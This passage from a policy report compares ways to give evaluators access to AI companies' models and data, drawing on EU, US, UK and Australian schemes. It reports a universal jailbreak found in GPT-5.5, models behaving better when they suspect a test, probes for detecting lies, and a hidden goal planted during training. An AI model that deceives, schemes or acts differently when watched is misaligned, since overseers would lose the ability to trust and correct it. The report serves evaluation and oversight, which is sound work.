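An AI company could reasonably have a similar fear that if it gave a public body its incident records to help prevent accidents, another department might want them for a contract dispute or a prosecution. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) recounts, although Anthropic had earlier given government testers details of its safety filters. Nobody has shown that officials misused those details, but a company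 in that position would think carefully about what to share next.

Australia's data-sharing law, which bans the use of shared data for enforcement, is a useful start. An intermediary would also need technical limits that no official could waive by order. No single administrator should be able to copy a whole dataset, and someone outside the agency should hold the access logs. Borges had to become a whistleblower partly because the people he was worried about were inside the organisation that was supposed to protect the data.

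### Who appoints, who pays and who can say no

The academics in the 2020 election project took no money from Meta, but Meta had some influence over who they were. Social Science One's founders recommended Stroud and Tucker to Meta, and the two recruited most of the team from Social Science One's members. Wagner noted that one could describe these people as already vetted by Meta. A public panel with open applications is safer, provided that neither the companies nor a single minister appoints a majority of its members.

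Refusing payment would also have excluded researchers at poorer universities, as Wagner pointed out, because they would have had to find their own money for assistants and publicity. A compulsory levy on AI companies, set by law and collected by someone other than the intermediary, would avoid this problem without letting a company reduce its contribution after a critical report.

The power to revoke a designation protects the public from a bad intermediary, but a minister could also use it to remove one that is doing its job well. The law should list the grounds for revocation, such as a serious breach or an undeclared conflict of interest, and let the intermediary appeal to a court. A fixed term of about five years, as in Britain and Australia, would give the intermediary time to make unpopular decisions.

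An intermediary's overall approval rate can hide a pattern in what it rejects. Suppose an intermediary approves 38 of 40 applications to study how users misuse AI models, but only two of ten to study whether companies' own safeguards failed. It could truthfully report that it approved 80% of applications, and nobody outside would know that it had rejected most of the studies companies feared. Publishing every refusal, with the topic, the reason and any objection from the company, would reveal the pattern. Some topics would have to be described vaguely for security reasons, so an auditor should be able to read the full list.

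Whether the intermediary should also regulate depends on what it handles. Companies will report fewer near misses to a body that can fine them, so an incident collector should not regulate. But companies have little reason to open their training data voluntarily, so the body that decides who may search it needs a regulator's backing, even if the two are separate organisations.

### How the AI bodies compare

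The European Union has gone furthest in giving evaluators legal backing. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model when a company has not supplied enough information, or to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can demand access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

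The experts must be independent of AI companies, but they work for the Commission, which chooses the question and can keep the answer confidential. The Act gives outsiders no way to apply for access. The researcher studying the deleted files could only suggest that someone open an investigation.

The US and UK institutes have expertise but little legal authority. Each is part of a government department and tests models by agreement with the companies. In April 2026, after six hours of work on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past safety controls across many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version before release. The publication Transformer objected that the public had only OpenAI's word that the problem was fixed.

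Under US proposals for licensed verifiers, a state approves private bodies and developers choose among them. A 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate these bodies and given the developers certified by them some protection against lawsuits over injuries. Such protection strongly encourages developers to take part, but it also encourages them to look for the most lenient verifier. The state laws enacted in 2026 are limited to audits, registration and a small pilot.

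Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed proposal for private auditing in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit, to use confidential information to check AI companies' safety claims. They define four assurance levels by how much an auditor has to take on trust. At the first level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, though nobody yet knows how to do that.

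Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting auditors' independence through disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and companies in either direction, and standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also call for an urgent search for alternatives to having the audited company pay for the audit. They propose that a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" oversee the auditors under government-approved standards, with the power to revoke their accreditation.

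| Body or proposal | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who pays? | Who can stop the work? | Can it penalise an AI company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts under the EU AI Act | The Commission | The Commission | The Commission or a court | No, but the Commission can |
| US testing centre | The government | The government | The government or the company | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | The government | The government | The government or the company | No |
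| Licensed verifiers (SB 813, 2025 version) | The developer, from a list the state approves | Probably the developer | The state, by revoking approval | Only by withholding certification |
| Auditors under Brundage and colleagues' plan | Probably the company, on standard terms | The company, until there is an alternative | The accrediting body, by removing the auditor | No |

None of these bodies or proposals clearly requires anyone to publish refused requests for access. Such a rule would take little effort to add and could apply to the voluntary schemes immediately.

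### The argument over government designation

Supporters of designation can point to what happened when companies were free to withdraw. Meta ended its election project after one election. Anthropic redacted much of the best evidence in METR's published assessment of the company. Just Security's article concluded from the Meta studies that governments should require platforms to give researchers data, and Wagner also wanted research that didn't need a platform's permission. A company would find it much harder to ignore a body that can ask a court to enforce its requests than to ignore a disappointed academic.

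Opponents can point to Social Security, and to signs of political influence over the AI institutes. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department reportedly chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to direct its AI testing centre, then changed its mind while he was already being brought in and picked Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. An evaluator whose leadership can change that abruptly will find it hard to promise companies or researchers that its rules will last. Governments are still entitled to choose their officials, and Burns's past work at AI companies could have raised a different concern about independence.

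Large companies can also influence the rules by lobbying. According to Transformer, Anthropic spent $1.56 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $1 million. Either could push for rules that suit a company with a large compliance department and burden smaller rivals. Auditors have interests too. AVERI, the nonprofit that Brundage works for, endorsed the Illinois audit bill, and several of his co-authors work for organisations that could carry out the audits they recommend. That doesn't make them wrong, but legislators should also hear from people without such interests.

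Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the government supervises a private body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, to inspect the firms that audit public companies. Compulsory fees fund the board, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its members.

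The PCAOB's history offers evidence for both sides. It has inspected auditors for two decades with powers that no audit firm could take away. But the accounting firm KPMG hired some of its staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, which let KPMG clean up its files in advance. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019. Changes of government have also affected the PCAOB's leadership. The SEC removed its chair in 2021, a few months after a new president took office, and the next chair left at the SEC's request in 2025. An AI version would have to guard its list of planned tests at least as carefully, and its members would need fixed terms that a new administration could not cut short without cause.

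Industry control does not avoid these problems. SAFE, the proposed incident exchange, would admit government agencies only as observers, which would protect it from ministers but leave it dependent on its members. It would probably be better to designate the intermediary by statute, with a narrow purpose written into the law, funding from a levy, fixed terms, and public reasons for every refusal. A determined government could still repeal or ignore the statute, so the intermediary should hold as little as possible. An official who took it over would then find access rules and logs, but no secrets to copy.

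## Whether brokered access produces useful findings in time

Even a secure and independent intermediary is of little use if its findings arrive too late. AI companies replace their models every few months. For example, the UK AI Security Institute was testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-5.6 Sol by July. One health data service has produced important findings faster than that, but other schemes have taken longer just to decide whether a researcher can start.

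### OpenSAFELY's study of Covid-19 deaths

In spring 2020, much of the evidence on who was likely to die of Covid-19 came from patients already in hospital. Williamson, Walker and colleagues (2020), in *OpenSAFELY*, studied the general population instead. They took the records of 17,278,392 adults in England whose family doctors used TPP's software on 1 February 2020, and linked them to death certificates using a code derived from each patient's NHS number. By 6 May, 10,926 of these patients had died with Covid-19 listed on their death certificates.

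The results are hazard ratios, which compare the death rates of two groups after adjusting for other differences between them, such as age and existing illness. A ratio of 1.59 for men means their death rate was 59% higher than that of otherwise similar women.

| Group | Compared with | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 80 or over | Aged 50 to 59 | 20.6 (18.7 to 22.7) |
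| Men | Women | 1.59 (1.53 to 1.65) |
| Most deprived fifth | Least deprived fifth | 1.79 |
| Black people | White people | 1.48 (1.29 to 1.69) |
| South Asian people | White people | 1.45 (1.32 to 1.58) |

The figures on ethnicity were probably the most valuable. They showed that most of the extra risk of death in ethnic minorities had some cause other than poverty or existing illness, which some people had suspected were the explanation. The ratios for Black, South Asian and mixed groups ranged from 1.62 to 1.88 after adjustment for age and sex alone, and from 1.43 to 1.48 after adjustment for illness, deprivation and everything else in the analysis. A separate study of English family doctors' records, *Risk factors for excess all-cause mortality during the first wave*, reached broadly comparable results on ethnicity once it allowed for these groups' lower death rates in ordinary years.

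*Nature* published the study on 8 July, nine weeks after the last day of data. Despite the speed, the researchers checked a result that looked wrong. The full analysis suggested that current smokers were 11% less likely to die. The researchers traced this mostly to the adjustment for chronic lung disease, which hides some of the harm from smoking because smoking can cause the disease. With adjustment for demographic factors alone, smokers were 7% more likely to die, too small a difference to show an effect either way. Analysis could not fix the gaps in the data, which covered only 17% of London's practices and lacked a recorded ethnicity for about a quarter of the patients.

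Several things made this speed possible. The records were already in TPP's data centre in a single format, and doctors updated them daily. The researchers wrote their code on synthetic data, and only two of them needed access to the real records to run it. The team was working on behalf of NHS England, and TPP staff were among the authors. An AI intermediary could also use synthetic data and limit access to a few people, but it would find it much harder to get this kind of cooperation from a company under investigation.

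### Four years of requests in Australia

When data holders are less keen to share, few requests may succeed. One example is Australia's Data Availability and Transparency Act, which licenses linkers and other users of federal data. According to the statutory review published by the Department of Finance, all eight agreements registered under the Act were between federal bodies building a single disability dataset, and no other request had succeeded. Even the agencies building that dataset said they would stop using the Act for it because the process was too difficult.

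Agencies took an average of 39 days to assess a request, although two of them averaged 79 and 111 days. Prompt refusals lower the average, which makes the scheme look better than it was. Monash University described researchers who waited three months under the Act before the agency told them to reapply through its own procedure, which took another three months. Universities Australia said that some requests took up to two years.

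Demand for data was high. An informal survey of 19 federal agencies in June 2024 found more than 11,000 sharing agreements outside the Act. Agencies preferred procedures they knew, and the Act let them refuse a request for any reason. If several agencies held parts of a dataset, any one of them could block the request. The review also found that an agency pays for the work of sharing and takes the blame for a leak, while most of the benefit goes to others. An AI company has the same reasons to refuse.

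Researchers can face long delays even when the people in the data have consented. GenV, a children's health project in Victoria, had permission from nearly 125,000 people to link their records, including those from Medicare. But a medical research institute runs the project, and such institutes can't apply under the Act, so it had to approach each agency separately. An application often took about six months.

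The review recommended that agencies agree to share by default and refuse only on limited grounds that someone else can review. The government was still drafting its response in May 2026, less than a year before the Act is due to expire, according to the Department of Finance's *Data Availability and Transparency (DAT) Act* (2026), a briefing for a parliamentary hearing. By the end of March, four years after the Act took effect, the scheme had 41 accredited bodies and had received 39 requests. The government's request portal had also handled 25 requests under other rules. Together, the two kinds of request had led to 27 instances of data sharing.

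### The first applications under Article 40

Under Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act, a regulator can order the largest online platforms and search engines to give approved researchers unpublished data for studying "systemic risks", such as threats to elections. Applications opened on 28 October 2025. By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The roundtable was meant to prepare for the first data requests to platforms, so apparently no researcher had received data this way in the nearly seven months since applications opened.

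Catalina Goanta, Anda Iamnitchi and a colleague applied on the first day for TikTok data to study how paid political content had spread during Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator refused their application on 19 February, 16 weeks later, which is about the 80 working days that the rules allow (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026, *If at first you don't succeed*).

The application failed five of seven criteria. The team worked full-time at universities but had not proved that they were eligible researchers, because their documents were in the wrong language for the Irish regulator. The regulator also wanted more evidence that they were independent of commercial interests and could keep the data secure, more justification for the data and dates they had chosen, and a clearer account of what they would publish. Their security plans followed standards that had satisfied research funders.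 Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that Article 40 is a legal procedure, and that applicants should involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

They accept that they applied too early, before regulators had published much of their guidance, so their experience is weak evidence of how long later applications will take. But a first-week check for missing documents could have caught the language problem without a 16-week wait.

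The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, may also remain a bottleneck. It is responsible for 15 of the 25 designated platforms and search engines, according to its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). The law firm Matheson explains that even after approval, a platform can ask for changes to the request, go to mediation, or challenge the order in the Irish courts. The European Commission enforces the platforms' duties, and has already fined X in enforcing a related duty to give researchers public data.

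Some of the 49 applications concern AI features. In a Mozilla-supported report, *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) pointed out that Article 40 could cover AI products that the largest platforms build into their services. By then, two campaign groups had used Article 40 to ask Microsoft for data on its Copilot assistant. An AI safety researcher could therefore try this route now, but only for models that a designated platform or search engine offers as part of its service.

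### Findings about a retired model

Suppose a company releases model A on 1 January and an evaluator applies to study it the same day. The company replaces its model every three months, approval takes six months, and the study takes two.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 January | The company releases model A, and the evaluator applies |
| 1 April | Model B replaces A |
| 1 July | Model C replaces B, and the evaluator gets approval |
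| 1 September | The evaluator reports a fault in A, which the company retired five months ago |

How much the delay matters depends on the fault. A fault with a 70% chance of surviving each replacement has a 49% chance of surviving two and appearing in C, so the company could reasonably reply that the finding may no longer apply. A weakness in the filter for training data might last longer, because companies reuse their data and software. If it had a 95% chance of surviving each replacement, it would have about a 90% chance of appearing in C. The evaluator with the biology question can therefore wait longer than the researcher studying the deleted files, whose warning would reach customers after most of them had changed models.

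If a model is current for only three months, the Irish refusal alone took too long. The Australian average of 39 days would leave about seven weeks for research, which is workable if access is approved.

An intermediary could shorten the wait by approving an evaluator and a question for a whole family of models for perhaps two years, so that each new release would require only a notice. The approval would have to bind the company, which might otherwise repeat the assessment, as some Australian agencies did with bodies that already had accreditation.

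An intermediary could also vet a permanent pool of specialists who run searches for other people. Evaluators could then submit code without each needing clearance to see dangerous or confidential material. But a small pool of specialists might grow close to the companies, and a researcher with an unusual question would depend on the specialists to understand it.

Fixed question sets would be faster still. The intermediary could run the same searches on every new training set and report within days how much hazardous material the filter had missed. A company that knew the searches could prepare for them, so some should come from a sealed list and change each time. Even then, the searches would find only problems that somebody had thought to look for.

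METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows that a narrow inquiry can produce findings quickly. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers carried out the investigation and spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR published its findings in August, within weeks of OpenAI's disclosure. But the investigators had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

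These remedies don't help if the model is no longer available when the evaluator gets approval. Harrington and Vermeulen found that most developers did not disclose enough about which version of a model researchers were using, or did not keep it stable, so others could not repeat the research. An intermediary should require companies to keep each retired version usable, with its filters and standing instructions, for a year or two. The evaluator in the example could then test A, B and C together in July and report whether the fault was still there.

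### How much access an audit needs

An evaluator who asks for less access may get an answer sooner. Goyal and colleagues tested how far more queries or computing power could make up for an auditor's limited access to a model.

The researchers trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job. Access ranged from the model's answers alone, through the probabilities behind them, to its hidden layers (the intermediate stages of its computation). They also varied the number of queries and the size of the probe, and ran each combination 64 times. If a probe with many queries and little access performed as well as one with few queries and more access, an auditor could make up for limited access with more queries, or the reverse.

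In one task, the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with different gaps. With reasonably large probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because an auditor can estimate the gap from the model's answers alone, given enough of them. If a model approves about half of all applicants, 50 queries per group would measure the gap to within about 20 percentage points, and 5,000 per group would measure it to within about two.

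Another task tested whether a probe could detect a dishonest developer who answered a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to reverse the result. A probe given only the yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, however many queries it had. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its score rose by 0.08 when it was also given the number behind each answer, by another 0.06 with the hidden layer nearest the output, and by a further 0.05 with the layer nearest the input. An auditor who suspects the developer of substituting answers therefore can't make up for shallow access by asking more questions.

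The last task used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters and tested how well the probe could tell whether a reply was a lie. Access to one hidden layer raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, the probe scored 0.90 without hidden layers and 0.98 with one. With one layer and only 100 transcripts, it scored 0.92. A company could therefore give an auditor most of the benefit of hidden-layer access by exposing a single layer through a restricted interface.

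These probes were trained on models that had been told to lie. On other kinds of lie, such as a model denying knowledge it had, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. More training data often lowered the score slightly, perhaps because the probes had overfit to the lies they were trained on. An intermediary that relied on one fixed lie detector could easily miss a new form of deception.

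The first two tasks used tiny models with five inputs each, so their exact figures are little evidence about commercial systems. The amount of access needed also varied between language models. The probe scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma from the text alone, so a legal minimum based on Gemma might be too low for Mistral. The study gives good reason to set access by the type of question, but it doesn't yet justify exact limits.

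### What evaluators still want

Some tests of deception require more than reading a hidden layer. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), written with AVERI, describes an experiment in which Apollo and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model to see whether it behaves better when it recognises a test. The rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed the model's thoughts about being tested, and in another comparison it fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such thoughts. An evaluator who can only send questions and read answers can't run this experiment.

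An evaluator also can't rely on a model to mention its suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview wrote 0.8% of the time that it might be in a test, but its internal states suggested that it suspected one 6.5% of the time. Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators to have the model's raw reasoning, its internal states, versions with weaker safeguards, and the ability to train it further. If a company's own staff used a method, outside evaluators should get something equivalent unless the company can show that they don't need it. This default is sensible because it makes the company justify the difference. The experiment with o3 is strong evidence that some of this access matters.

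Harrington and Vermeulen interviewed researchers with a wider range of interests and found more basic gaps in access. In 2024, none of the leading developers they examined gave outsiders training data or information about how people used their models. Embedded evaluators have since obtained some of both, but a researcher without a contract probably still has little access to either.

### Which questions need the training data

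Evaluators often ask for training data when something easier to provide would do. For other questions, there is no good substitute.

| Question | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| Does the model treat two groups differently? | Many queries |
| Will it help someone make a weapon? | Queries, with safety filters on and off |
| Does it lie, or behave better in tests? | Raw reasoning and internal states, and sometimes the ability to change them |
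| Why did several companies' agents delete files? | Linked incident records and a register of model versions |
| How much dangerous material did the filter miss? | A search of the training data, or a summary that somebody has checked against it |
| Did the company train on a particular book? | A search of the training data |
| Did training give the model a hidden goal? | Possibly the training data and the model's weights |

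The evidence for the last row comes from an experiment cited by Goyal and colleagues. A team with a model's weights and training data discovered a goal that the model's developers had hidden, while a team that could only query the model did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the experiment doesn't show whether it could have found the goal without the data.

For the biology question, many users would need only the company's summary of how much hazardous text got past its filter, if someone independent had checked it against the data. The intermediary could check the summary for each new training set. Other evaluators could then rely on the result, and only those with a reason to doubt it would have to apply to search the data themselves.
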